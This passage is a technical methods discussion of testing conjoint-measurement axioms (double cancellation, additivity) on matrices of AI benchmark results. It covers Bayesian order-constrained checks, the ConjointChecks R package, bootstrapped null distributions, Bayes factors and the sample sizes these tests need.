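
In 2001, the statistician George Karabatsos introduced a Bayesian method that takes sampling error into account, and he used it to reanalyse part of Perline and colleagues' data. It asks whether probabilities that obey the axioms could plausibly have produced the observed results. For one 3×3 block, the method works as follows:

1. Record the number of trials N and the number of successes n in each cell.
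2. Measure how well a candidate probability p explains a cell by its binomial likelihood, which is proportional to pⁿ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁿ. Multiply the likelihoods of the nine cells.
3. Draw many sets of nine probabilities, allowing only sets whose order satisfies the axioms and favouring those with a high likelihood. These draws form the order-constrained posterior.
4. For each cell, find the range that contains the middle 95% of the draws. This is the cell's 95% credible interval.
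5. Flag a violation in the cell if its observed proportion, n/N, falls outside the interval.

According to *Measurement Theory*, a chapter of an online textbook, step 3 uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. In outline, the algorithm repeatedly proposes a small change to the current probabilities and rejects any change that would break the permitted order. Of the remaining changes, it accepts all that improve the fit and some that worsen it, so the draws cover the whole range of plausible values.

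An example with two cells shows the effect of sample size. Suppose the pilot runs indicate that Model B is stronger than Model A, but on one item A succeeds in 60% of the new runs and B in 45%. The intervals below are approximate and assume that, before the new runs, all pairs of success probabilities with B's at least as high as A's were equally likely.

| Runs per model | Model | Observed proportion | 95% credible interval | Flagged? |
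|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A | 0.60 | 0.32 to 0.64 | No |
| 20 | B | 0.45 | 0.41 to 0.72 | No |
| 200 | A | 0.60 | 0.47 to 0.57 | Yes |
| 200 | B | 0.45 | 0.48 to 0.58 | Yes |

A raw count would record a reversal in both cases. The Bayesian check records a reversal only with 200 runs, when it is no longer plausible that B is at least as good as A. It then flags both cells, although perhaps only one is unusual.

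### What Domingue changed

Benjamin Domingue revised the method in his doctoral dissertation, *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales* (Domingue, 2012), and in a later article of the same name (Domingue, 2014). His main change was to the orders permitted in step 3. Student and Read explain that Karabatsos's restrictions were stricter than additive conjoint measurement requires, and that Domingue revised them to match single and double cancellation.

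A flag is evidence against an axiom only if the sampler can draw every order the axiom allows. For example, Model A's score on item 2 is higher than Model B's score on item 1 in some additive tables and lower in others. A sampler that ruled out either order in advance would produce flags in perfectly additive tables.

Domingue also tied the check more closely to the Rasch model, whereas Karabatsos had presented his method as part of nonparametric item response theory. Domingue sorted people by total score and items by the proportion of people who solved them, which gives the same order as the Rasch model's estimates. Researchers can therefore run the check before fitting the model. If the data pass, fitting the Rasch model gives the scale values.

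In his dissertation, Domingue found that an existing test scale thought to satisfy the axioms under Karabatsos's approach failed under the revised one. The revised approach has looser restrictions, which should normally produce fewer flags, so the change in restrictions is unlikely to fully explain the failure. The choice of blocks, or the standard for how many flags are too many, may have mattered more. A verdict can depend on details of the procedure, so a study should report them.

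### Running the check with ConjointChecks

Domingue's R package ConjointChecks (version 0.2.0, December 2024) carries out the revised method. For ordinary test data, the researcher starts with a table of 0s and 1s, with one row per person and one column per item. The function `PrepareChecks` groups people by total score, applies the ten-person minimum mentioned earlier, and returns two matrices. N holds the number of responses in each cell, and n holds the number of correct ones.

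The main function, also called `ConjointChecks`, takes these two matrices and draws 3×3 blocks from them. The researcher can ask for a number of random blocks or for all adjacent blocks, those made up of three neighbouring rows and three neighbouring columns. The default is one random block, which is enough to check that the program runs but not enough for a useful test. Domingue used 5,000 random blocks in his 2014 article, and Student and Read did the same.

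Domingue reported that random blocks were a more stringent test than adjacent ones. A likely reason is that neighbouring rows and columns often have very similar success rates, so most of their differences are too small to show a clear violation. A table of 20 rows and 50 columns has 864 adjacent blocks but more than 22 million blocks in total. A random sample of 5,000 blocks would include each cell 45 times on average.

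Two other settings affect the result. The credible interval covers 95% unless the researcher changes it. The function checks only double cancellation by default, and setting the `single` option to true adds single cancellation (independence). A report should state which axioms were checked, since adding one changes what a given violation rate means.

The output includes the percentage of checks that flagged each cell and the number of times the cell was sampled. A plot shows these percentages item by item, which helps show whether the flags are concentrated in a few columns. The package then averages the percentages into two violation rates, one unweighted and one weighted by the number of people in each score group. For example, if a group of 10 people has a violation rate of 30% and a group of 190 has a rate of 4%, the unweighted rate is 17% but the weighted rate is only 5.3%.

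Domingue found that weighting lowered the rates but separated additive from non-additive data more clearly. Weighting makes sense for score groups because the smallest groups have the noisiest proportions.

### Simulated data and a reading test

Domingue tested the method on simulated data sets of 15,000 people and 45 items. It distinguished data generated by the Rasch model from data generated by a three-parameter model, which gives each item its own slope and guessing floor as well as its own difficulty. He also notes in his dissertation abstract that the method was sensitive to violations that come from the items. Unequal slopes and guessing floors would cause this kind of violation on an AI benchmark.

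He then applied the method to human responses on a reading assessment designed to support an equal-interval scale. Student and Read report that the violation rate was more than twice the average rate in Rasch data simulated for a similar number of people and items. With samples this large, the rate varies little between simulations, so they accept the difference as evidence against additivity. The assessment apparently did not produce the interval scale its designers intended.

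### Why 5% is not a cut-off

A violation rate above 5% does not by itself show that the axioms fail, even though the method uses 95% credible intervals. Student and Read found that Steele used 5% as the cutoff in a 2023 study of cognitive effort. Every data set in that study came from the Rasch model, so the data were additive by construction, but some of the rates exceeded 5% and Steele counted them as violations.

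Student and Read's simulations show how much the rate can vary when the Rasch model is true. They generated about 100 data sets for each condition in the table and checked 5,000 random blocks in each data set. The table shows average weighted violation rates.

| People and items | Items similar in difficulty | Items varied in difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, 20 items | 5.7% | 3.2% |
| 1,000 people, 50 items | 11.2% | 7.0% |
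| 250 people, 20 items | 12.9% | 8.5% |
| 250 people, 50 items | 19.9% | 15.2% |

All these data sets satisfy the axioms, yet the highest average is six times the lowest. This happens because the 95% refers to where the true probability lies, not to how often the observed proportion falls inside the interval. Without order restrictions, the interval would surround the observed proportion and the method would never flag anything. The restrictions pull neighbouring estimates towards one another whenever the observed proportions are out of order. Proportions are out of order more often when they are noisy or when the true probabilities are close together, which explains the higher rates for items of similar difficulty. Proportions are noisier when score groups are smaller, either because fewer people took the test or because a longer test divides them among more possible totals.

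A violation rate can still be useful for comparisons. In 2021, Domingue and Dimitrov computed it for two ways of scoring the same kind of data and concluded only that one was closer to an interval scale than the other. But to decide whether a single data set is compatible with the axioms, we need to know what rate to expect from additive data of the same size and difficulty.

### Simulating a null distribution

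Student and Read obtain that expected rate with a bootstrap, which means simulating new data from a model fitted to the real data. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the Rasch model to the data, which gives an ability for each person and a difficulty for each item.
2. Use these estimates to simulate 100 new data sets of the same size.
3. Run the same check on each simulated data set. The 100 violation rates form the null distribution, which shows how much the rate varies by chance when the Rasch model is true.
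4. Find where the real violation rate falls in this distribution. If it lies above a percentile chosen in advance, such as the 95th, reject the claim that the data support an interval scale.

Student and Read applied this to 1,000 people's answers to 24 mathematics items from the Swedish Scholastic Aptitude Test. The weighted violation rate was 8.1%. The simulated rates averaged 5.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points and a maximum of 6.9%. Because the real rate was about 4.5 standard deviations above the simulated average, they rejected the interval scale. On a test of 50 items of similar difficulty, Rasch data averaged 11.2%, so a rate of 8.1% would have been unremarkable.

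The usual measures of fit did not detect a problem. Two standard Rasch statistics, infit and outfit, compare the size of the errors in predicting answers to an item with the size expected under the model, so a value of 1 is ideal. For these items, infit ranged from 0.85 to 1.20 and outfit from 0.81 to 1.24, within the traditional limits of roughly 0.7 to 1.3. Karabatsos had reported a similar result in 2001.

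With 100 simulations, the procedure can place the real rate only to within about one percentile, so a stricter threshold needs more simulations. Error in the estimated abilities and difficulties also makes them more spread out than the true values. Since a wider spread produces fewer flags, the simulated rates may be slightly too low, and the test may reject slightly too often. Student and Read suggest pulling the estimates towards their average before simulating. In their simulations, though, the test rejected true Rasch data only 2% or 3% of the time at the 95th percentile, so false alarms were not a problem. The test did miss violations in smaller samples, detecting unequal slopes reliably with 1,000 people but hardly at all with 250.

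### When each row is one AI model

If each row is an AI model run repeatedly, the researcher should skip `PrepareChecks` and supply N and n directly. Domingue's manual does this for the released prisoners and the Danish recruits, whose published tables already contained grouped proportions. For 20 models run 100 times on each of 50 items, N would be a table of 20 rows and 50 columns with 100 in every cell, and n would hold the number of successes. If `PrepareChecks` were given one row per run, it would treat each run as a separate person and group the runs by total score, which would mix runs of different models and split up runs of the same model.

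The two tables in the manual run from low scores to high and from hard items to easy ones. An AI matrix should be arranged the same way, with the order of models and items fixed by the pilot runs. Setting the `single` option to true is also worthwhile, because rows for individual models lack the built-in agreement with independence that score groups have.

Running every cell the same number of times is simpler, because the weighted and unweighted rates are then equal. The package uses one weight for each row, since everyone in a score group answers every item. If a researcher ran the expensive items fewer times, the number of runs would vary within a row, and a single weight could not represent those differences.

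The binomial likelihood assumes that all N runs are independent. If a server returned the same cached answer in 90 of 100 runs, the cell would contain at most 11 independent results. An interval computed with N = 100 would be much too narrow, and the method would flag differences due to chance. The researcher should therefore count only independent runs in N.

The bootstrap also needs adapting for AI models. Student and Read simulate individual answers and then group the simulated people by total score. The researcher can instead fit the Rasch model to the table of successes, with one ability per AI model and one difficulty per item, and use the fitted probability in each cell to simulate a new number of successes out of N. The researcher then runs the check on each simulated table, keeping the rows and columns in the same order as in the real one. Without the grouping, the test no longer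 relies on the total score holding all the information about ability.

However, the null distribution comes from the Rasch model, which is only one of many additive models. If the true probabilities are additive but follow a different curve, the Rasch model may put some cells further apart than they are, and the simulated violation rates will be too low. When the violation rate in the real data is only just above the threshold, it would be sensible to repeat the simulation with another additive model, such as one based on the normal curve, before rejecting additivity.

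The method checks only 3×3 blocks, so it would miss the higher-order violation in the earlier 3×4 table, no matter how many runs each cell contained. *On Bayesian Testing of Additive Conjoint Measurement Axioms Using Synthetic Likelihood* (Karabatsos, 2017) presents a later method that tests the whole hierarchy of cancellation axioms together.

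## Testing the whole matrix with Bayes factors and simulation

In a matrix of 20 models and 50 items, every cell belongs to 201,096 3×3 blocks, so one odd success rate can cause many flags. The bootstrap accounts for this because its simulated tables contain the same overlapping blocks. However, it does not extend Domingue's checks to the higher-order conditions.

Researchers who test axioms about choice have faced a similar problem. In *Bayesian inference and model comparison for random choice structures*, McCausland and Marley (2014) criticise studies that test many necessary conditions separately instead of testing a necessary and sufficient set jointly. They mention that Iverson and Falmagne overturned the conclusions of a 1969 study by Tversky when they dealt with statistical problems of this kind in 1985.

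### The Bayes factor for one 3×3 block

A Bayes factor is the ratio of how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Heck and Davis-Stober (2018), in *Multinomial Models with Linear Inequality Constraints*, describe a simple way to compute it when one hypothesis restricts the order of some probabilities and the other, the unconstrained model, allows any values. We draw many sets of probabilities from the unconstrained model before it has seen the data (the prior) and after (the posterior). Then

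Bayes factor = share of posterior draws that obey the restriction / share of prior draws that obey it

Their first example tests whether patients are less likely to take too many tablets when they have more daily doses. The proportions who took too many were 16 of 40 (40%) on one daily dose, 4 of 36 (11%) on two and 2 of 15 (13%) on three. Three probabilities can fall in six orders, so one prior draw in six obeys the hypothesis. The Bayes factor of 2.11 means that about 35% of the posterior draws obey it. The last two rates are slightly out of order, so a raw count would include a violation, but the data mildly favour the hypothesis.

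For a 3×3 block, the calculation has four steps:

1. Draw nine cell probabilities from uniform distributions, and keep only the draws in which the models and items follow the order fixed by the pilot runs.
2. Find the share of these draws that satisfies double cancellation. The 42 possible orders of the cells are equally likely, and 36 satisfy the axiom, so the share is 36/42.
3. Draw from the posterior. For a cell with n successes in N runs, this is a beta distribution with parameters n + 1 and N − n + 1. Again keep only the draws with the right order of models and items.
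4. Find the share that satisfies double cancellation, and divide it by 36/42.

If a researcher ran each cell in the earlier example of a violation 200 times and observed the success rates in the table, then by a rough calculation about 3% of the posterior draws would satisfy double cancellation. The Bayes factor would be about 0.04, or 25 to 1 against the axiom. With more runs, the share of draws that satisfy the axiom would approach zero, so the evidence against it can grow without limit.

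The Bayes factor can favor the axiom only slightly. Even if every posterior draw satisfied double cancellation, it would be 42/36, or about 1.17, which would raise someone's confidence in the axiom from 50% to only 54%. The limit is this low because the block already had a six in seven chance of passing under the unconstrained model.

Some additive blocks do not even reach this limit. In the equally spaced block described earlier, all three comparisons are exact ties, so more runs never establish which cell in each pair is higher. With many runs, the posterior share averages 75% over repeated experiments, which gives an average Bayes factor of about 0.88. A perfectly spaced standard sequence therefore tends to produce slight evidence against the axiom.

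Heck and Davis-Stober also compare a restricted model with its complement, which allows only the values that the restriction forbids. In the tablet example, this raises the Bayes factor from 2.11 to 2.70. For double cancellation, it means the Bayes factor is no longer capped at 1.17. If 99% of the posterior draws satisfied the axiom, the posterior odds would be 99 to 1, compared with prior odds of 6 to 1, so the Bayes factor would be 16.5. But we could conclude only that the block almost certainly has one of the 36 permitted orders. Many blocks from a benchmark with unequal slopes also have a permitted order, and with enough runs their Bayes factors would be just as large.

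A report should state whether the order of models and items was part of the hypothesis. Without step 1's restriction, only one prior draw in 8,640 has the right order, and only one in 10,080 both has that order and satisfies double cancellation. The Bayes factor for both axioms could therefore reach 10,080, but nearly all of it would come from independence.

The limit of 1.17 holds for any continuous distribution, not just the uniform, as long as the nine probabilities are drawn from it independently, because all 42 orders are then equally likely. But a researcher might expect cells in the same row to be related, because they come from the same AI model. McCausland and Marley developed priors with dependent probabilities for choice data. A dependent prior for benchmark cells would change the prior share and therefore the limit.

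### Why double cancellation is not a single region

Heck and Davis-Stober's more efficient methods require a list of linear inequalities that must all hold at once. These inequalities define a convex region, so the average of any two permitted tables is also permitted.

Double cancellation requires that if two premises hold, a conclusion also holds. Equivalently, the first premise fails, the second fails, or the conclusion holds. Each of these three conditions is a linear inequality, but only one of them has to be true, and the resulting region is not convex. The example below changes two of the nine cells in the earlier worked block.

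| | Model A on item 2 | Model C on item 1 | Double cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 0.32 | 0.35 | Satisfied |
| Second block | 0.12 | 0.57 | Satisfied |
| Average of the two | 0.22 | 0.46 | Violated |

Model B scores 0.30 on item 1, Model B scores 0.60 on item 3 against Model C's 0.70 on item 2, and Model A scores 0.55 on item 3. In the first block, Model A scores higher on item 2 than Model B does on item 1, so the two premises point in opposite directions. In the second block, all three comparisons point the same way. In the average, the premises point the same way and the conclusion points the other way. If the blocks were results under two prompts, averaging them would create a violation that appears under neither prompt, even though the models and items are in the same order under both.

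A researcher can get back to a convex region by predicting the complete order of the cells. If the pilot runs suggested that Model A's true rate on item 3 was 0.35 instead of 0.55, the predicted order of the worked block, from lowest to highest, would be

A1, A2, B1, A3, C1, B2, B3, C2, C3

Eight inequalities between neighbouring cells describe this order. Heck and Davis-Stober's R package, multinomineq, accepts them as a matrix with one row per inequality. It uses a Gibbs sampler, which updates one probability at a time while holding the others fixed. If B1 is currently 0.30 and C1 is 0.40, the sampler draws a new value for A3 from its beta distribution, restricted to values between 0.30 and 0.40. The permitted values always form one unbroken range because the inequalities define a convex set.

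Predicting one order is much riskier than predicting double cancellation, so a correct prediction provides more evidence. Given the order of models and items, only one prior draw in 42 has the predicted order, so the Bayes factor can reach 42. But a wrong prediction counts only against that order, since 35 other additive orders remain possible. The method suits a researcher whose pilot runs separate the cells clearly. If two cells are too close to rank, the researcher can omit the inequality between them and still have a convex region.

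To test double cancellation itself, we need the union of all 36 additive orders. Their Gibbs sampler cannot handle a general union because the permitted values of a cell may have gaps. But to compute the Bayes factor, we only have to count how many draws satisfy at least one of the orders.

### Larger tables and matched items

We can also test every order of cancellation at once by counting. We use the Gibbs sampler to draw tables in which the models and items keep their order, which is a convex restriction. We then use the earlier linear programme to check whether each table has an additive representation. The share of tables that have one replaces the share that satisfy double cancellation.

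Larger tables can provide stronger evidence for additivity. Based on the earlier counts of additive orders, the Bayes factor can reach 3.6 for a 4×4 table and about 6 for a 3×7 table. This maximum grows without bound as tables get larger, because the share of orders that are additive tends to zero.

Testing the whole hierarchy can produce a higher Bayes factor than testing double cancellation alone, because a stricter hypothesis rules out more possible results and so gains more support if the data agree with it. In the 4×4 table, 7,592 of the 24,024 orders satisfy double cancellation, so its Bayes factor cannot exceed 3.2, while the maximum for full additivity is 3.6. McCausland and Marley found a similar result with real choice data, where the Bayes factors were higher for random ranking than for the triangle inequality, a weaker condition that random ranking implies.

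Computation limits this method to small tables. In a 20×50 matrix, almost none of the ordered draws would be additive, and the share would be too small to estimate by counting. The Gibbs sampler makes it feasible to get ordered draws. Without it, only about one prior draw in 871 million would put the models and items of even a 4×4 table in the right order. The sampler can also handle many inequalities. Heck and Davis-Stober used 75,834 inequalities on 20 probabilities to test whether 30 people's preferences among gambles were transitive, and the 90 data sets took 54 minutes. Keeping a 20×50 matrix in order needs only 1,930 inequalities.

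When shares are small, Heck and Davis-Stober add the inequalities in stages, estimate the share that survives each stage, and multiply the results. The region sampled at each stage must be convex, so this method works for a predicted order but not directly for additivity in general. In a related problem, they solve a linear programme for every draw, and warn that this takes a lot of computation when a hypothesis requires millions of draws.

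Even a very large Bayes factor for additivity would show only that additivity predicts the results much better than the unconstrained model does. The unconstrained model treats the cells as unrelated apart from the order of rows and columns, which few people would believe about a benchmark. A two-parameter model with nearly equal slopes might also predict the results far better than the unconstrained model, so the Bayes factor would not show that the slopes are exactly equal.

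Matched items offer stronger evidence from a small table. In the earlier design, one pair of cells matches at 40% and another at 60%, and additivity predicts that Model A on item 3 and Model C on item 1 will match too. An exact tie has zero probability under a continuous prior, so counting draws would never find one. Heck and Davis-Stober describe the usual solution of testing whether the difference lies within a small margin. If both rates are equally likely to fall anywhere between 40% and 60%, they lie within two percentage points of each other in 19% of prior draws. The Bayes factor can therefore reach about 5.3, compared with 1.17 for an ordinary block. However, it would take about 5,000 runs in each of the two cells to put 95% of the posterior within that margin. This calculation assumes that the first two matches are exact.

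### Testing response patterns

Karabatsos (2005), in *The exchangeable multinomial model as an approach to testing deterministic axioms*, works with response patterns instead of cell probabilities. The method sorts each respondent's answers into patterns, labels each pattern as obeying or violating an axiom, and estimates the probability θ that a pattern obeys it. The posterior for θ is a beta distribution, so the Bayes factor can be computed without sampling.

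One example uses data from a memory experiment in which 109 people tried to recall words on four trials, although the table headings label the data as simulated. Trials and words are the two factors, and each cell contains a 1 if the person recalled the word. Double cancellation involves three comparisons, so there are eight possible patterns, and two of them violate the axiom. The responses of 88 people (81%) satisfied it. The Bayes factor in favour of θ being at least 0.75 was 9.0, which Karabatsos described as moderate support.

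That conclusion looks too generous. Each comparison tests whether one result is at least as high as another, so ties count. If every recall were an independent coin flip, about 81% of people would still obey double cancellation. Triple cancellation, the next condition in the hierarchy, has the same problem. 94 people (86%) obeyed it, which Karabatsos called strong support, but about 88% would obey it if recalls were coin flips. The data may well not be random, but a high conformity rate does not show that they are additive.

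The method is also poorly suited to a response matrix. In the memory experiment, one person supplied every cell, so it made sense to treat that person's results as a pattern. When the rows are different AI models, a pattern would have to arbitrarily pair a run of Model A with a run of Model B. The method better suits a design that crosses items with prompting methods, where each AI model completes the whole table. Even then, researchers would need to compare the conformity rate with the rate in simulated non-additive data.

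### Synthetic likelihood for the whole hierarchy

Karabatsos's later test of the whole hierarchy also allows for uncertainty about the order of the cells. The likelihood under additivity is intractable because calculating it directly would mean averaging over a vast number of permitted orders.

Synthetic likelihood replaces this calculation with simulation. In general, it works as follows:

1. Choose candidate values for the unknown quantities and simulate many data sets from them.
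2. Reduce each simulated data set to a few summary statistics.
3. Fit a normal distribution to the simulated summaries.
4. Calculate how probable the real data's summaries are under that distribution. The result stands in for the likelihood of the candidate values.

Karabatsos combines synthetic likelihood with importance sampling, which draws candidates from a convenient distribution and weights each one to correct for the difference between that distribution and the posterior. The result approximates a Bayesian analysis without an explicit likelihood.

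Karabatsos illustrated the method on a classic survey data set and on simulated data. In principle, it is the Bayesian method best suited to matrices too large for counting draws. But the approximation can be poor if the summary statistics leave out relevant information or are far from normally distributed. Before using the method on benchmark results, a researcher should test it on simulated matrices of the same size, some generated by the Rasch model and others with unequal slopes. If it can't distinguish the two kinds, its result on the real matrix will mean little.

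### Predicting held-out cells

Researchers can also test additivity through prediction. They hide some cells, fit an additive model and an interaction model to the rest, and compare how well each predicts the hidden results. The Rasch model is an obvious choice for the additive model, and the two-parameter model or the map used by Luo and colleagues could serve as the interaction model. Researchers should spread the hidden cells across the matrix so that every AI model and item still has results to fit. This approach suits most public data because it works on large matrices, even when cells are missing, and needs only one answer per cell.

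The Rasch model's main extra assumption is additivity on the log-odds scale, whereas conjoint measurement allows any order-preserving rescaling.

This can mislead. In an invented example, two AI models with abilities of 0 and 2 each answer two four-option items with difficulties of 0 and 2. Guessing sets a floor of 25% on the chance of success for both items, and above that floor the chance follows the Rasch curve.

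| | Easy item | Hard item | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.625 | 0.339 | 1.18 |
| Stronger model | 0.911 | 0.625 | 1.81 |

The order of the cells depends only on ability minus difficulty, so the table is additive. But on the log-odds scale, the gap between the items is larger for the stronger model. A two-parameter model can fit this by giving the easy item a steeper slope, so on a larger matrix of such items it would probably predict better than the Rasch model. A researcher who relied on that comparison would reject additivity because of a shared guessing floor, which does not violate any cancellation condition.

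One precaution is to include several additive models, such as one with a guessing floor and one based on the normal curve, or to estimate the shape of the curve from the data. If an additive model with a different curve predicts as well as the interaction model, the apparent interaction may come from the choice of scale. But no list of curves covers every possible rescaling. The comparison also depends on the form of the interaction. A model with item slopes may not capture a preference for particular answer letters, so the additive model could predict better even though the order of AI models changes from item to item.

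Prediction can also miss real violations, because they may have little effect on the average error. Suppose an additive model predicts a success rate of 45% in a cell where the true rate is 55%. The expected log loss in that cell rises from 0.688 to 0.708. If one cell in nine has an error of this size and the others have none, the average loss rises by only about 0.002.

A false additive model can therefore predict better than a more flexible one. Suppose the researcher holds out some runs from every cell, fits both models to 100 of the remaining runs per cell, and gives the flexible model a separate probability for each cell. Estimation error adds about 0.005 to the flexible model's average log loss on the held-out runs. In a large matrix, the additive model has far fewer parameters to estimate, so it would predict better even if its misfit added 0.002 to its log loss. With 1,000 runs per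 cell, the flexible model's estimation error would add only about 0.0005, and the flexible model would predict better.

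## How many models, items and repeated runs the tests need

Repeating runs makes the estimated success rate in each cell more precise, while adding items or models provides more comparisons, some of which may reveal violations that the existing rows and columns cannot show.

### Runs for one block

In the worked 3×3 block, double cancellation fails because Model A scores 0.55 on the easy item and Model C scores only 0.40 on the hard one. A study has 80% power if it would detect the difference in 80% of repeated experiments. To reach that power with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each of two cells with true success rates p and q needs about

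7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)² runs.

| True success rates | Runs per cell |
|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.40 (conclusion) | 170 |
| 0.30 and 0.20 (first premise) | 290 |
| 0.70 and 0.60 (second premise) | 350 |
| 0.52 and 0.50 | 9,800 |
| 0.99 and 0.98 | 2,300 |

A violation requires all three comparisons to reflect real differences. With 350 runs per cell, the chance that all three reach significance is only 68%, and raising it to 80% takes about 430 runs per cell.

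If the researcher has used pilot runs to predict the direction of each comparison, the tests can be one-sided, and 350 runs per cell are enough for 80% power. As with the two leads in a reversal, testing each comparison at the 5% level keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% or below. The three comparisons use only six of the nine cells, so this test takes about 2,100 runs.

Halving a gap roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it, so the number of runs planned depends heavily on the pilot estimate of the gap. These estimates tend to be too large because researchers pick blocks in which the gaps look large. With 20 pilot runs per cell, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The true gap could easily be 5 points when the pilot shows 15, so it is safer to plan for a smaller gap than the pilot shows.

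Testing several blocks also increases the number of runs needed. With ten separate blocks, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 40%. Dividing the threshold by ten keeps that chance to at most 5%, but a block like the one in the worked example would then need about 610 runs per cell.

### False alarms from nearly equal cells

Suppose two cells have true success rates of 0.52 and 0.50, and the researcher runs each 20 times. The observed rates will be in the wrong order about 39% of the time and tied about 12% of the time. If a coin flip settles the ties, the order comes out reversed about 45% of the time. Reducing the reversal rate to 5% would take about 3,400 runs per cell.

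An analysis that accepts every observed order will therefore be wrong almost half the time on such pairs. Adding runs until the difference becomes significant increases false alarms. If two rates are truly equal and the researcher tests them after each fifth of the planned runs, stopping at the first significant result, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 14%. Researchers should fix the number of runs in advance and count pairs that remain unclear as undecided.

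### Success rates near 0 or 1

Cells with success rates near 0 or 1 need many more runs to detect the same difference in ability. The gap between 0.98 and 0.99 is about the same in log-odds as the gap between 0.50 and 0.67, but detecting it takes about 2,300 runs per cell instead of about 130.

If a model solves an item in all 100 runs, its true success rate could still plausibly be as low as 97%. Two models with perfect records on an item may therefore differ considerably in ability, and their results on that item don't show which is ahead. A benchmark that the strongest models have nearly saturated may have few items suitable as columns.

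### Runs cannot replace items or models

AI researchers rarely repeat runs hundreds of times. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, ran 12 models on 21 benchmarks, with 4 runs per item on most of them, 8 on several mathematics benchmarks and 32 on four small sets of competition problems. For four agentic benchmarks, they used existing results with one run per item. These numbers are more reasonable for their purpose, estimating item difficulty by pooling the models, than for an axiom test. With 32 runs per cell, the chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 0.55 and 0.40 is about 23%. With four runs per cell, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a significant result only when one cell has 0 successes and the other has 4. At those success rates, this happens about 1% of the time.

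Sun and colleagues also place a benchmark's items along a difficulty axis and study whether the benchmark can detect that a model has improved within some range of difficulty. They prove that if the range fits inside a gap with no items, no number of runs can guarantee better detection than chance. Enough runs will detect the improvement if the range is wider than the largest gap.

Axiom tests can detect violations only within the range of abilities and difficulties that the models and items cover. If two item curves cross outside the models' range of ability, running those models 10,000 times would not reveal the crossing. A researcher who already has precise estimates for each cell should therefore spend further budget on new models or items, particularly ones that fill gaps in ability or difficulty.

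In a hypothetical example, running each of 12 models 350 times on each of 20 items requires 84,000 answers. A pilot with 20 runs per cell requires 4,800, and following it with 610 runs in each of the six relevant cells of ten separate blocks requires another 36,600. The second design uses about half as many answers and tests the chosen blocks more strongly, but it provides little evidence about the rest of the matrix.

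### What 250 and 1,000 respondents can show

Student and Read give the most relevant power figures for the Bayesian check, although they simulated human-style test data. Their first study, the source of the violation rates given earlier for Rasch data, also included items with unequal slopes, drawn from a narrow range (0.8 to 1.2) or a wide one (0.5 to 1.7).

The second study used 50 items of widely varying difficulty and compared each simulated data set with its own bootstrapped null distribution. The table shows how often the study rejected an interval scale because the violation rate was above the 95th percentile of that distribution.

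| | Equal slopes | Slopes from 0.5 to 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 people | 2% | 6% |
| 1,000 people | 3% | 97% |

With 250 people, the average violation rate was 14.9% for equal slopes and 14.8% for unequal ones, so no choice of threshold could have separated them. With 1,000 people, the averages were 7.0% and 8.4%, and the rates varied so little between data sets that this difference was enough to separate them. At the stricter 99th percentile, the method still rejected 87% of the data sets with unequal slopes.

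The 97% figure applies only to widely varying slopes. In the first study, slopes between 0.8 and 1.2 produced violation rates that were hard to distinguish from those of the Rasch model, even with 1,000 people. The two distributions overlapped by 79% to 93%, depending on the test. A benchmark with mildly unequal slopes could probably pass at this sample size, even though it violates the Rasch model's assumptions.

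### Why these figures do not transfer to AI models

An AI study does not necessarily need 1,000 models. In a human test, each person answers an item once, so the precision of a cell depends on how many people share a total score. A 50-item test has 51 possible totals, so a sample of 1,000 people averages about 20 per total and a sample of 250 averages about five. If Student and Read kept the software's default minimum of ten people per total, only the most common totals would have remained in the smaller samples.

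Their results for shorter tests fit this explanation. With 250 people and items of similar difficulty, widely unequal slopes raised the average violation rate by 0.73 standard deviations on a 20-item test but by only 0.04 on a 50-item test, where score groups are smaller. In an AI matrix, though, the researcher can put 100 or 1,000 runs in every cell, however many items there are.

Treating 20 models with 50 runs each as 1,000 respondents would be equally wrong. A sample of 1,000 people usually covers many levels of ability, but all 50 runs of a model reflect the same ability. Twenty models therefore provide at most 20 levels, and several may be nearly equal. More runs show whether these 20 models satisfy the axioms on these items, but they provide no evidence about other models.

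Researchers therefore have to estimate the power of an AI design by simulating it. Student and Read recommend this for human data too. Before analysing the Swedish mathematics test, they simulated data sets of the same size with similar abilities and difficulties but unequal slopes, and their procedure rejected 98% of them. The simulation for an AI study should use the planned models, items and runs, and include the kinds of violation that AI data may contain, such as a preference for certain answer letters.

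### Fitting item response models to few AI models

The bootstrap and the comparisons of held-out predictions both depend on fitted item response models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how well such fits work under AI benchmark conditions. Benchmarks have few models and many items, the reverse of the usual human test, which has many people and few items. The models' abilities may also be skewed or clustered, for example when a leaderboard contains one group of weak models and another of strong ones.

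Jiang and colleagues took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated response matrices under three item response models. They compared four estimation methods across 18,000 conditions. Classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. The methods that could handle large matrices sometimes gave unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few AI models or when abilities were not normally distributed.

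A wrong fit makes the null distribution wrong too. Fitted abilities that are too far apart make false alarms more likely, and abilities that are too close together may make real violations look like noise.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tried to fit a two-parameter model to results from 15 AI models, far below the recommended minimum of 200 respondents that it cites. The fit did not converge, even with a penalty on extreme slopes. The estimated abilities ranged from −15.9 to 11.1 and the difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2, although with a slope of 1, an ability only 5 above the difficulty gives a success rate above 99%. The fit still had a higher likelihood than the one-parameter fit, which the paper attributes to having twice as many parameters. Someone who compared only the two likelihoods could have mistaken this for evidence of unequal slopes.

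Fitting an item response model can fail even with results from many AI models. Qu and colleagues used results from 2,211 AI models, but a standard R package for item response models failed to converge on four of their six benchmarks. They attribute such failures to badly conditioned data, including items that nearly every AI model answers the same way.

Estimation methods often assume a particular distribution of abilities because a single answer to each item provides too little information about each respondent. With hundreds of runs per cell, the researcher can fit the Rasch model without that assumption, giving every AI model and item its own parameter. But item slopes are harder to check with few AI models, because 12 models give only 12 points on each item's curve.

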